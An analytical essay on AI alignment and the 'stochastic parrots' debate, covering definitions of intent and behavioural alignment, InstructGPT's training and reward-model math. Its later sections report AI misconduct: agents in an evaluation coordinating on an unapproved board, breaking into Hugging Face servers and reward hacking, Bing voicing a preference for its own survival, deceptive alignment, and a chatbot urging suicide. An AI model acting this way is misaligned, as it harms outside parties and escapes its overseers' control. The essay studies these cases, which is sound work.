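In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for her employer because she believes he likes them is aligned with him even if he prefers oranges. Telling her about the oranges makes her a better assistant but no more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" and gave an example of misalignment in which a system wants the future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

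Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans don't have an incentive to maximise it. By the same reasoning, training a language model to predict text doesn't establish that predicting text is its motive. He adds that the question of alignment may not be meaningful for a very limited system, such as one that can't recognise its operator.

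In *Alignment of Language Agents*, released the month "Stochastic Parrots" was presented, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) discuss two kinds of alignment for systems that only produce text. The "behaviour alignment problem" is to create an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants, and the "intent alignment problem" is to create one that intends to do what a human wants. An agent with the right intentions still needs the competence to carry them out. Developers can also try to get the right behaviour without mentioning intent, by specifying an objective that captures what people want and training the system to optimise it. Kenton and colleagues thought it unclear whether the systems of the time had intent at all.

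They also show how much one can describe without it. Deception might seem to require intent, since a liar means to mislead. But Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from research on animal signals, under which a system deceives a person if three conditions hold:

1. The person registers something from the system, which may include its silence.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if some claim were true.
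3. The claim is false.

"Benefit" here can mean a higher reward in training. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for users' approval, and it tells a user that a bad business plan is sound. The user rates the answer highly, as people do for good advice. The chatbot has deceived the user in this sense, whether or not it meant to. A false statement that doesn't benefit the system counts as an error instead. A pure text predictor would therefore rarely deceive anyone, because its training score depends on fixed text and not on how readers react.

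The AI company Anthropic gave a definition that developers could test more directly. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A harmless assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias", and should refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. This covers much of what "Stochastic Parrots" warned about, including subtle bias that contains no rude words.

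In an appendix, Askell and colleagues describe alignment in terms of aims, as the overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. An agent whose only desire is to satisfy someone else's desires is then maximally aligned with that person. They argue that an assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group is likely to be highly aligned with it in this sense. But they define all three qualities by what the assistant "will always try" to do, which already assumes that it tries to do things. The inference is weaker if testers have only seen good outputs, because of a possibility that Kenton and colleagues mention, "deceptive alignment", in which a system acts as if it were pursuing the objective its developers trained it on while it actually pursues another.

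### A reference with a slur in it

Suppose a manager types the opening lines of a job reference for a former employee and has a text predictor finish it. The model adds three sensible sentences and then a slur against the employee's ethnic group. This output is unacceptable by any ordinary standard for references, so the model's behaviour is misaligned. Whether its goals are also misaligned depends on what those goals are, and the question has no answer if it has none. If its goal is to continue text as people on the web would, the slur may be consistent with that goal.

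Nobody has to decide whether the model has aims before the manager or the employee can complain, or before the developer can train the model to write references without slurs. That training would be behavioural alignment even if the model has no aims.

Good aims don't guarantee good behaviour. An assistant trying to write a kind reference for an employee might use a word without knowing that it is a slur in the employee's country. Christiano would call that assistant aligned but mistaken. Conversely, a system with hostile aims might write excellent references for years.

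### From the harms to control of behaviour

Bender and colleagues do not argue that their concerns call for alignment, but their paper supplies much of the material for such an argument. It would go like this:

1. Most of the harms they describe reach people through a model's outputs.
2. People give a general-purpose text generator inputs that nobody can list in advance.
3. Word lists and cleaner training data cannot exclude every harmful output.
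4. Anyone who releases such a generator ought to prevent the harms they can foresee.
5. So they must shape how it responds, by some standard of acceptable conduct.
6. Shaping how a system responds to fit such a standard is behavioural alignment.

The first premise, that the harm comes through a model's outputs, is true of abuse, biased text, leaked personal data and mistranslation. It is also true of a program that sorts job applications, because the score it gives is an output. It is false of the energy, money and research effort spent on models, which would still be spent if their answers were better.

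Researchers also disagree about which of the harms that come through outputs are alignment problems. Kenton and colleagues discuss only unintended harms that result from a designer's mistake. They set aside malicious use, misplaced trust in a system, uneven performance across dialects and the unfair distribution of benefits, which they call important but separate issues. On their account, an extremist filling a message board with generated posts does not show that the model is misaligned, because the model did what its user wanted.

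Askell and colleagues would count that case. They note that a single AI probably can't be fully aligned with two people whose desires conflict, and give the example of someone who wants help building a bomb to use against others. An assistant that refuses is less aligned with the bomber but more aligned with everyone else. So whether the recruiter's posts are an alignment failure depends on whose wishes count, and a definition that considers only the user leaves out many of the people "Stochastic Parrots" argues for protecting.

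The same output can also be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI faced this problem when they built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they note that toxic text from a public chatbot could hurt people, while the same text might help train a better toxicity detector. They first asked raters whether each output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They then had raters record narrower things, such as whether an output denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

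Nobody can list all the inputs a language model will receive. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues sorted a set of prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. About 46% were requests to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for brainstorming and 8% were chat. The researchers' illustrations of typical prompts include a request for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career and one for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. Large models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so users can invent uses that the developer never considered.

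This premise is true only of general-purpose systems. A speech recogniser that uses a language model to score possible transcriptions has a narrow job, and its makers can describe its inputs fairly well. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to choose concrete uses like this one, so they could reply that the list of inputs is long because the developer chose to build a general-purpose system.

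A case that Kenton and colleagues cite is the best evidence for the third premise. A group of doctors tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients. In one exchange, the patient asked whether they should kill themselves, and the model replied "I think you should". The reply was harmful because of the question it answered. No word list would contain any of its four words, and no developer could remove them from the training data, because they are harmless in almost every other conversation.

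Some harms appear only across many outputs. Kenton and colleagues mention a model that more often implies that a doctor is male than female. Each sentence may be fine on its own, so a filter that checks one sentence at a time can't detect the pattern. The developer needs a standard for how the model behaves over many answers.

Cleaner training data does help. Ouyang and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers removed the documents most likely to lead a model to produce certain harmful phrases. A model trained on the rest generated less harmful text and was only slightly worse at predicting language. But removing toxic text can make a model worse at recognising toxicity, which matters if the developer wants to use the model to detect it.

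This premise holds word lists and data cleaning to the standard of excluding every harmful output, which no method meets, including post-training. It supports the more modest claim that they leave a lot of harm for other measures to prevent.

Curating training data can be a form of alignment. Kenton and colleagues attribute misaligned behaviour to "misspecification", a gap between what designers intended and what they built. One of their examples is training data collected from the web, which contains biases and factual errors, some of which they expect filters to miss. A team that curates its data so that the model will write fairer references is therefore doing behavioural alignment before training starts. Curation also serves purposes outside alignment. Documentation, for instance, lets outsiders hold a developer to account even if the model's outputs do not change.

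The fourth premise, about the duty of whoever releases a model, is close to the demand at the end of the 2021 paper that developers of systems that mimic people must block foreseeable harm. The premise applies only to those who release a model, so someone who thinks companies should not release general-purpose generators can accept every premise without needing the conclusion.

A company that releases a language model can also reduce harm without changing what the model writes, by watermarking the text or restricting who has access. These are safeguards but not alignment, and Christiano explicitly excludes techniques like locking an AI in a very secure box. Changing the model's responses is also the wrong fix for some harms. DeepMind's researchers found that their model Gopher predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and that the gap did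 not narrow in larger versions. Training Gopher to be polite would not help speakers of African American English much, but training it on more and better text in their dialect might.

The argument therefore holds for harms such as abuse, bias and dangerous advice from a released, general-purpose text generator. Watermarks and access limits don't change what ordinary users receive, and data cleaning leaves too much harmful text in the training set, so someone has to shape the model's responses.

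### Choosing the standard

To shape a model's responses, someone has to decide which responses are acceptable. "Stochastic Parrots" called such decisions political. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. When these contractors compared outputs, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers say their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

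Alignment techniques work for bad standards as well as good ones. Askell and colleagues warn that people could use them to train capable systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression, and they say that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. A racist organisation could train a model to put slurs in every reference, and the model's behaviour would be well aligned by the organisation's own standard. So preventing these harms requires behavioural alignment to a standard that protects the people affected, not just to whatever the developer wants.

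Philosophers commonly divide the alignment problem into a normative question, about which standards a system should meet, and a technical one, about how to make it meet them. "Stochastic Parrots" recommends panels of affected people and value sensitive design, which are methods for addressing the normative question. Training on human ratings cannot answer that question by itself. The two questions are also hard to separate because, as Kenton and colleagues note, the choice of whose wishes to follow affects how much data a developer can get and how reliable the data are, and therefore which techniques will work.

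Developers still need a standard even though people disagree about what it should be. If a developer releases a text predictor without adjusting it, its output will still reflect the habits of whoever wrote the most on the web. But the disagreement does limit how much a developer can claim. Outsiders can check a specific claim such as "we trained the model not to use slurs in references", but "we aligned the model" is incomplete unless the developer specifies with whom.

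### A translator should keep the insult

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) doubt that it makes sense to align a model like Gopher, their 280-billion-parameter language model, without knowing what people will use it for. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation system may have to preserve it, because softening an insult makes the translation inaccurate. One application may even need both kinds of behaviour. Developers sometimes use the same model to generate answers and to judge them, so the model has to be familiar with the abuse it should avoid generating.

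In another of their results, Gopher's descriptions of Syria often included words like "flee" and "escape". A developer could make the model describe all countries in equally positive terms, but this might erase historical and political context.

Partly for these reasons, Rae and colleagues think that many harms are better addressed after the main training, when developers know the application. They add that large models are so expensive to train that mistakes in the initial training take a long time to correct, whereas developers can quickly revise fine-tuning as facts and social values change. This is their answer to something like the "value-lock" problem, and it differs from the 2021 paper's emphasis on acting early. They accept that some problems, including leaks of private information and poor performance for some languages and social groups, can be addressed in the initial training.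 They also concede that the advantage of acting later is an empirical matter. If later training can't correct a fault, the fault stays until someone trains a new model.

Rae and colleagues nonetheless agree with "Stochastic Parrots" that acceptable behaviour depends on the use. This makes a general-purpose assistant harder to align, but not impossible, because the request often supplies the missing context. If an employee is suing over the job reference and asks an assistant to translate it for the tribunal, the assistant should now keep the slur. "Never produce a slur" is therefore the wrong standard, because the right one depends on what the user is doing. Applying that standard requires responding to context, which is another reason a word list is inadequate.

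### Alignment researchers and the 2021 paper

Alignment researchers themselves connected the harms in "Stochastic Parrots" to alignment. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano was one of its authors. Early in their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues say that language models often make up facts, generate biased or toxic text, or fail to follow instructions, and the first work they cite for this is "Stochastic Parrots". They attribute these behaviours to the difference between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely", and they call the prediction objective "misaligned". They cite "Stochastic Parrots" again on the risks of deploying such models.

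This explanation concerns a mismatch between what developers trained GPT-3 to do and what people want from it, and doesn't attribute any desires to the model. To assess honesty, the researchers measured whether the model's statements were true, because they decided they could not infer its beliefs. So although they described their aim in terms of what users intend, they tested behaviour. The later training was meant to address toxicity and bias, but it reduced toxicity only slightly and did not reduce bias.

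The other groups cited each other's concerns too. Rae and colleagues credit "Stochastic Parrots" with highlighting many dangers of large models, and Kenton and colleagues call their own work complementary to it. Askell and colleagues used a small amount of high-quality data for alignment, and they name Solaiman and Dennison's "values-targeted" fine-tuning as the closest work to theirs. Bender and colleagues had cited the same work in their slides of September 2021, six months after they presented "Stochastic Parrots", so both sides were interested in at least one technique.

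None of this makes Bender or her co-authors alignment researchers. People who cite "Stochastic Parrots" show that they consider a problem theirs to work on, but Bender and her co-authors may still reject the solution, the company that applies it, or the name "alignment".

### Alignment for a system that may have no values

In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Millière (2023) defends using "alignment" to mean only that a system's behaviour fits a set of norms. He avoids the common description of the alignment problem as giving AI systems the right moral values, because having moral values might require beliefs, desires or self-awareness, which current language models plausibly lack.

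For Millière, the alignment problem applies to a system that meets two conditions. Its behaviour must have enough "degrees of freedom" that someone could meaningfully steer it towards the norms, and it must pose notable risks if nobody does. A pocket calculator meets neither condition, because there is nothing to steer beyond getting the sum right and little risk if nobody tries. The text predictor that wrote the job reference meets both, because it could have finished the letter in countless ways, some of which would have kept the employee from getting a job. Millière's examples of existing risks include stereotypes, hate speech and false information, so the harms in the 2021 paper are among his reasons for saying that the problem already exists. He also notes that people who call these models stochastic parrots and people who see them as close to general intelligence broadly agree that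 the models can do harm.

He is hopeful about the normative question and pessimistic about the technical one. He argues that developers don't have to discover the best possible values, because a simple set of widely supported norms would be enough to rule out clearly unsafe behaviour. That seems right for slurs in job references, but less so where people sincerely disagree about what is offensive. He also treats these norms as norms of speech, since the standard models of 2023 only produced text. Developers have since connected models to tools that run code, so the norms now have to cover actions as well.

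Millière is pessimistic because large models can learn a task from the prompt. If a user supplies a few English sentences with French translations, a large model can translate the next one without any change to its parameters. This ability makes the models useful, but it also lets a malicious prompt steer them towards behaviour that their developers trained them to avoid. He concludes that developers can't remove the weakness without severely reducing what the models can do. He was judging the models and methods of 2023, and later ones could prove him wrong.

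Millière chose his definition of the alignment problem, and a critic might object that he chose it so that the problem would apply to language models. But the definition does not determine whether a given model has that much freedom or poses that much risk. The critic could still prefer to call the work "content moderation" or "product safety". One reason to keep the word "alignment" is that the methods are the same. Researchers first developed training on human feedback for simple simulated robots and Atari games, long before anyone used it to stop chatbots from being rude. The main reason against the word is that people can mistake success at preventing rudeness for success at giving a model the right goals. Askell and colleagues themselves worried that people would use progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness, or conclude that the problem was already solved.

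## Whether a system without intentions can need aligning

A developer can train a model to keep slurs out of job references without assuming that the model wants anything. The argument that a "stochastic parrot" has nothing to align depends on the assumption that aligning a system means correcting what it wants. According to this argument, a language model means nothing by its words, so it has no goals and can't have the wrong ones.

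### Who makes the argument

One of the clearest published arguments that a system without intentions doesn't need aligning is a letter by Chris Zielinski, who studies what AI means for academic journals. The *Times Literary Supplement* printed it on 30 May 2025, and Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck* reproduces it. The letter never mentions parrots, but it compares a chatbot to a doll that says "Mama" when a child tilts it. Zielinski writes that chatbot text lacks the intentionality of all human utterance, and that its only intention comes from the person who prompts the software. He describes the alignment problem as the fear that AI will fail to match human intentions and end the human race, and he calls the usual examples "absurd and plainly unrealistic, since humans will continue to supply the prompts".

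That reason doesn't apply to the examples he mentions. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story, someone asks an AI to produce paper clips, and in the other example, someone asks an AI to fix global warming. A human supplies the prompt in both, and the disaster comes from how the machine carries it out. The stories may still be far-fetched for some other reason.

The software developer Gerard Sans comes closer to the wording of the dismissal when he says, in *The AI Alignment Illusion*, that there is "nothing to 'align' in what is essentially a token slot machine". His argument is more about chance than goals. The output is partly random, and a model that behaves well in one context may behave badly in another, so he thinks it is a mistake to call alignment a trait of the model. He still wants developers to build guardrails for particular contexts, which he would call "contextual control".

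Much of the remaining evidence comes from opponents. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers what it calls the "just a stochastic parrot" literature. It mentions readers of the journalist Kelsey Piper who objected that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically predicts the next token. Those readers were arguing about whether AI thinks, not whether it needs aligning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a version of the parrot claim in which text predictors have no goals of their own. It says this version appeals to people who are "dismissive of increased agency", but doesn't name any of them. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the metaphor, complains in a post he reproduces in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that anyone who uses it gets "a hundred AI bros" explaining that the technology doesn't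 work that way.

So the dismissal is a real view, but there is little evidence of anyone stating all of it, including the label, under their own name. People who accept its starting point but draw other conclusions are easier to find. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, states in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything", and argues that talking as if it could has harmful effects. Neither Zielinski nor Sans says that developers should stop trying to make their systems safe.

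### Four steps, one of them from the paper

Written out in full, the dismissal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is a stochastic parrot.
2. A system that understands nothing has no goals.
3. Only systems with goals need aligning.
4. So there is nothing here to align.

Bender and colleagues assert only that a language model is a stochastic parrot. They come closest to a claim about goals when they deny that generated text has communicative intent behind it. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads this passage line by line and points out that it describes what the *text* is grounded in, not everything the surrounding system may contain. In the next sentence, Bender and colleagues do mention the machine, but they deny only that it can share thoughts with a listener, and a system could lack that ability and still pursue a goal.

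*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* gives some independent support for this reading, since it is a critic's work. The post separates seven claims that people make with the label:

- The model is only a table of which words tend to follow which.
- It does not reason.
- What looks like reasoning is a brittle by-product of training.
- It cannot revise its beliefs.
- It cannot answer for what it says.
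- It has no ends of its own.
- It lacks consciousness, or a soul.

The post attributes three of these claims to the 2021 paper (those about reasoning, by-products of training, and being accountable for what one says), but not the claim about ends.

Two of the paper's authors have explained this year what they meant by "stochastic parrot." In March, Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, wrote that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that language models are intelligent, an error the phrase "was designed to name." *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, which discusses her essay in an added note, doubts that this was the phrase's original purpose. The original paper gives some support to both views. Its definition of the parrot describes a machine, but most of the surrounding discussion is about readers who infer a mind behind the text.

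According to the same note, Mitchell distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she says are not stochastic parrots. This affects the dismissal's opening premise. A product such as a coding agent contains a language model along with tools and other software, so someone who calls the whole product a stochastic parrot is claiming more than Mitchell does. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI" itself, arguing that people use it as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

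In a May 2026 Medium essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender clarifies that the phrase is a description, not an argument, and that it never meant "just" a parrot. The first point doesn't stop other people from using the description as a premise in their own arguments. The second matters more. Describing a model as stitching words together by probability leaves open what else is true of it. Adding "just" implies that nothing else important is true of it, and the dismissal depends on that claim.

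Bender says a remark by Stuart Russell about "randomized parrots" inspired the phrase "stochastic parrots". Russell is a computer scientist who has spent years warning that people could lose control of advanced AI, so a person can evidently compare language models to parrots and still take alignment seriously. His remark is not evidence that language models need aligning, because he may have thought the danger lay in other kinds of system.

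### From meaning to goals

Bender and Koller's octopus answers an islander's messages without understanding them, but it has a goal. In their story, it cuts the cable and joins the conversation because it is lonely and wants company. Its loneliness comes from being an animal, not from its skill at prediction, so the story gives no reason to think that a language model wants anything. The story does show, however, that something can have goals without understanding language.

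Someone who thinks language models don't need aligning because they have no goals could try a better argument from the paper. Bender and colleagues also deny that generated text is grounded in any model of the world. A system presumably has to represent the world somehow to want it to be a certain way, so a system without such a model couldn't have goals about the world.

This version depends on an empirical claim that looks weaker than it did in 2021. The Othello experiment found a representation of the board in a system trained only to predict moves. Salvaggio defends the original sentence by reading it narrowly. He allows that a language model may be grounded in a model of "its own world", the closed system of its training text, and he argues that even live train times reach it only as more text. That is a reasonable reading of a sentence about meaning, but it does little to support the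 dismissal, because a system that receives train times as text and buys tickets by producing text can still send someone to the wrong city.

Astral Codex Ten argues against the broader claim that a system trained to predict text can contain nothing but prediction. Like Christiano, it draws a comparison with evolution, noting that someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction. The post adds that, on a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what the senses will report next, so people are in a way predictors too. Its best evidence is a study of how Claude, Anthropic's model, predicts where a line of text will break, which requires keeping track of how many characters are already on the line. The researchers found a set of spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, which the model rotates to compare one quantity with another. A separate internal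 feature for every possible count would take about a hundred features, and a single feature that rose with the count would be too imprecise.

Training produced those spirals because they helped with prediction, and nobody at Anthropic designed them. Knowing what a system was trained on is therefore not enough to know what is inside it. But a system can count characters without wanting anything, and the comparison with people is limited because people also get hungry and tired. The study removes one argument against language models having goals, but it doesn't provide evidence that they have them.

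Whether the dismissal's second premise is true depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a felt desire, there is no agreed way to find out whether a language model has one. On a less demanding definition, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards some result and changes its method when something gets in the way. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because it finds another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first, even though it understands nothing about chess as a human pastime. Goals of this sort don't require understanding language, so on this definition the premise is false. If a goal requires felt desire, the premise may be true, but it is then much less useful for predicting what the system will do.

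*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says that, as an empirical claim, the idea that language models have no goals is "dead". It cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output also makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The post takes this as a sign of goal-like structures that persist across contexts. A sceptic can answer that the training changed which character the model imitates, and that the model now tends to continue any text in that character's voice. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, so "dead" seems too confident. But even if the sceptic is right, developers still have a model that behaves badly where they didn't expect it.

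### Whether alignment needs goals

A system without goals doesn't need goal alignment, more or less by definition, but it can still need behavioural alignment, which is about whether its outputs and actions meet a standard. The claim that such a system needs no aligning seems convincing partly because the word "alignment" covers both. Readers who agree that a text predictor can't have evil plans may then assume that nobody needs to work on what it writes.

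Sans would resist this, because his objection applies to behaviour as well. He says aligning a language model is like trying to remove the uncertainty from a dice roll. But developers can do some good without removing the uncertainty. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on cleaner text, which roughly halved its probability of producing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts, and its output was as random as before. Slot machines are also an odd comparison for his purpose, because manufacturers set their odds and regulators in many places check them.

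His point about context is better. If a model is polite in tests but abusive after an unusual prompt, calling it aligned is misleading. That is a reason to report the conditions in which a model was tested and how often it failed. But such failures don't show that alignment "was never there to begin with", as he puts it, just as brakes that work badly on ice don't show that a car has no brakes.

Sans also wants to rename alignment work "output moderation or filtering". That describes some of the work, but a filter checks text that a model has already written, whereas post-training changes the model's parameters and therefore what it tends to write. His phrase "contextual control" fits better, but it seems to differ from behavioural alignment only in name.

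### A motive that is only an act

Some researchers accept that a chatbot has no motives of its own but still regard its apparent motives as dangerous. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Unlike a person, a chatbot that says "I've thought of an object" has not picked one. If the user rewinds the game and asks it several times to reveal the object, it may name a different one each time, and each will fit all its earlier answers.

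Shanahan and his co-authors apply the same idea to self-preservation. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. They explain this as role play rather than evidence of an instinct to survive. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, which is full of machines that fight for their existence, and a conversation about shutting a model down can prompt it to play that part. But they argue that the role play matters once the chatbot can act. If it has access to email or a bank account, what it does in character has real effects, and somebody it tricks out of their savings has still lost the money even if it was only playing a role.

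This position accepts most of what the dismissal says about goals but rejects the claim that only systems with goals need aligning. A system without goals can still cause harm, just as an actor who has forgotten that a gun is loaded can shoot someone without meaning to.

A sceptic can agree with nearly all of it. To the sceptic, the Bing conversation is what one should expect from a stochastic parrot that was trained on many stories about frightened machines and assembled another. The chatbot had no access to anything it could have used to hurt the user. If a company later gives such a system a bank account, that decision creates the danger, and the obvious precaution is to withhold the account. Bender and Inie would add that calling the system an agent draws attention away from whoever made the decision.

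This is sensible advice to companies, and Shanahan and his co-authors could accept it. They illustrate their argument with only a few conversations, so it can't show how often a role-played motive would lead to harm. But companies have since connected language models to email, payment systems and software that runs code. Withholding a bank account no longer helps people whose assistants already have one, so someone has to control which roles the model plays and what it does while playing them.

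### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2026, roughly 700 of more than 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Before the break-in, the agents had begun exchanging messages on a board that nobody had approved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the evaluation was scored.

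Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, gives the sceptical interpretation. She criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who retold the incident as the rise and fall of a civilisation. Patel speculated about the frustration that the agents "felt", wrote that some of them "sacrificed" themselves, and compared one to Alexander the Great. Olson objects that he took the agents' reasoning logs at face value. One log contains the words "Emotional check" and "sacrifice", but she sees no evidence that the agent had an emotion or understood what dying is. She prefers OpenAI's explanation, which refers to extreme persistence on difficult tasks, unauthorised communication and "reward hacking". She also says OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

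Olson is right about the feelings. A language model trained on many war stories can write "sacrifice" in a log without having anything to lose. METR examined the agents' reasoning too, so its judgment about the agents' goals deserves some of the same caution.

But Olson's preferred explanation, reward hacking, removes the emotions from the story but still leaves an alignment problem. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend, and researchers have long treated it as a basic form of misalignment. Olson concludes that the real danger lies in inadequate safeguards, which suggests that safety work matters.

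In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers would name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it did. Bender and Inie revive this advice, which is useful for describing the break-in. Without the words "wanted" and "conspired", we would say that several hundred running copies of a program exchanged messages and then gained access to another company's computers without permission. Hugging Face would have just as much reason to complain if the break-in were described this way.

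The incident is also evidence against the idea that people are safe because they supply the prompts. OpenAI had set the agents a test, and attacking an outside company was not part of it. Agents that leave messages for one another can pursue a plan across conversations, since the plan can stay on the message board while individual agents start and stop. This weakens another common reassurance, that a language model can't pursue a plan because it keeps nothing once a conversation ends.

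The agents can naturally be described as having goals in the thinner sense, at least during the test, because they persisted and coordinated towards a result. A sceptic might reply that water also flows round obstacles on its way downhill, and nobody supposes that a river wants to reach the sea. This is an objection to the claim that the agents cared about the outcome. It is a weaker reason to leave them without safeguards, since towns build flood defences even though rivers have no intentions.

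### How much of the dismissal is left

People who say there is nothing to align may mean that no scheming machine will take over the world, that alignment research is a waste of time, or that all safety work is pointless. Each claim is stronger than the last, and the harms in the 2021 paper bear on them differently.

The harms described in "Stochastic Parrots" refute the claim that safety work is pointless for a system without intentions. Leaked personal data, a rejected job application and a mistranslated greeting that gets its writer arrested all hurt people, whatever the system understands. "Stochastic Parrots" spends most of its length on harms like these and on ways to reduce them, so anyone who cites its premise about parrots to argue that safety work is pointless misreads it.

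The claim about alignment research is a little easier to defend. Some of the paper's harms call for control over how a model responds, and much of the work on this, including the training on human ratings behind InstructGPT, came from people who called themselves alignment researchers. Rejecting all of their research would mean rejecting methods that address the paper's own concerns. But alignment researchers also study whether a system might hide its real aims from the people who test it, and biased text is not evidence that any system does this. A person could therefore take every harm in the paper seriously and still think that this part of the field studies an imaginary problem. Evidence that might change their mind has to come from elsewhere, such as the behaviour of agents in tests.

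The harms barely weaken the claim about takeover, which Bender accepts for reasons different from the dismissal's. El País reports that her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna finds no reason to think that AI could bring about an apocalypse. Her complaint in El Español about the fantasy of all-powerful machines concerns what the machines can do and who profits from exaggerating it. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand language.

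The other authors may not agree with her. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that Mitchell and others argued against developing autonomous agents on safety grounds in a 2025 paper, and that they credit current models with abilities well beyond parroting. Two people who wrote the same description of language models in 2021 can therefore disagree about how dangerous the systems built from them are. Their disagreement is about how capable those systems are and what companies connect them to, and the 2021 description doesn't answer either question.

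## What training has done about biased and toxic output

Bender and colleagues put most of their hopes in choosing the training data, but most research on harmful output has since concentrated on post-training. In a rough comparison of the experiments so far, post-training has done a fair amount to reduce harms that a person can spot in a single answer, but much less to reduce prejudice that shows up only across many answers. Choosing or filtering data has also had mixed results. It seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for making the model behave well.

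### How ratings change a model

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps, and many later assistants have used variations on them. First, contractors wrote sample answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This is still text prediction, but on text people wrote for the purpose. Next, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer in place of a person, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more probable.

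Suppose a manager asks for a reference for a warehouse worker, and the model produces two candidates. Answer A calls him punctual and careful. Answer B says the same and adds a slur. A contractor ranks A above B. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between the scores determines how likely it considers the contractor's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

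If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, it puts the probability that a person prefers A at 43%. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.85. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs that contractors have ranked. If it then scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.5, the probability is 88% and the penalty falls to 0.13.

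Suppose that, after the first step, the language model would write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Training on the score alone would teach it to write A every time. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a language model trained too hard against it can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the model that the first step produced. In the best compromise between score and penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If β is 1, for simplicity, the odds of A against B rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the probability of B, the slur, falls from 40% to about 8%.

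Real training only approximates this, and it involves a vast number of possible answers instead of two. But the example shows why post-training tends to make bad answers rarer without ruling them out. It also shows how much depends on what the contractor can see. Suppose B contained no slur and was only slightly cooler in tone, because the worker had a foreign-sounding name. A contractor who saw this one request might have no reason to prefer either answer. If contractors split evenly between A and B, the reward model learns to score them equally, and the third step leaves the odds where they were. (The same reliance on what raters like can teach a model to flatter its users.)

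### What InstructGPT's training changed

In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Correcting a model this way therefore uses far less energy than training a new one, which is relevant to the concerns about energy use in the 2021 paper.

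Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models invented facts on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source. GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. On a separate set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

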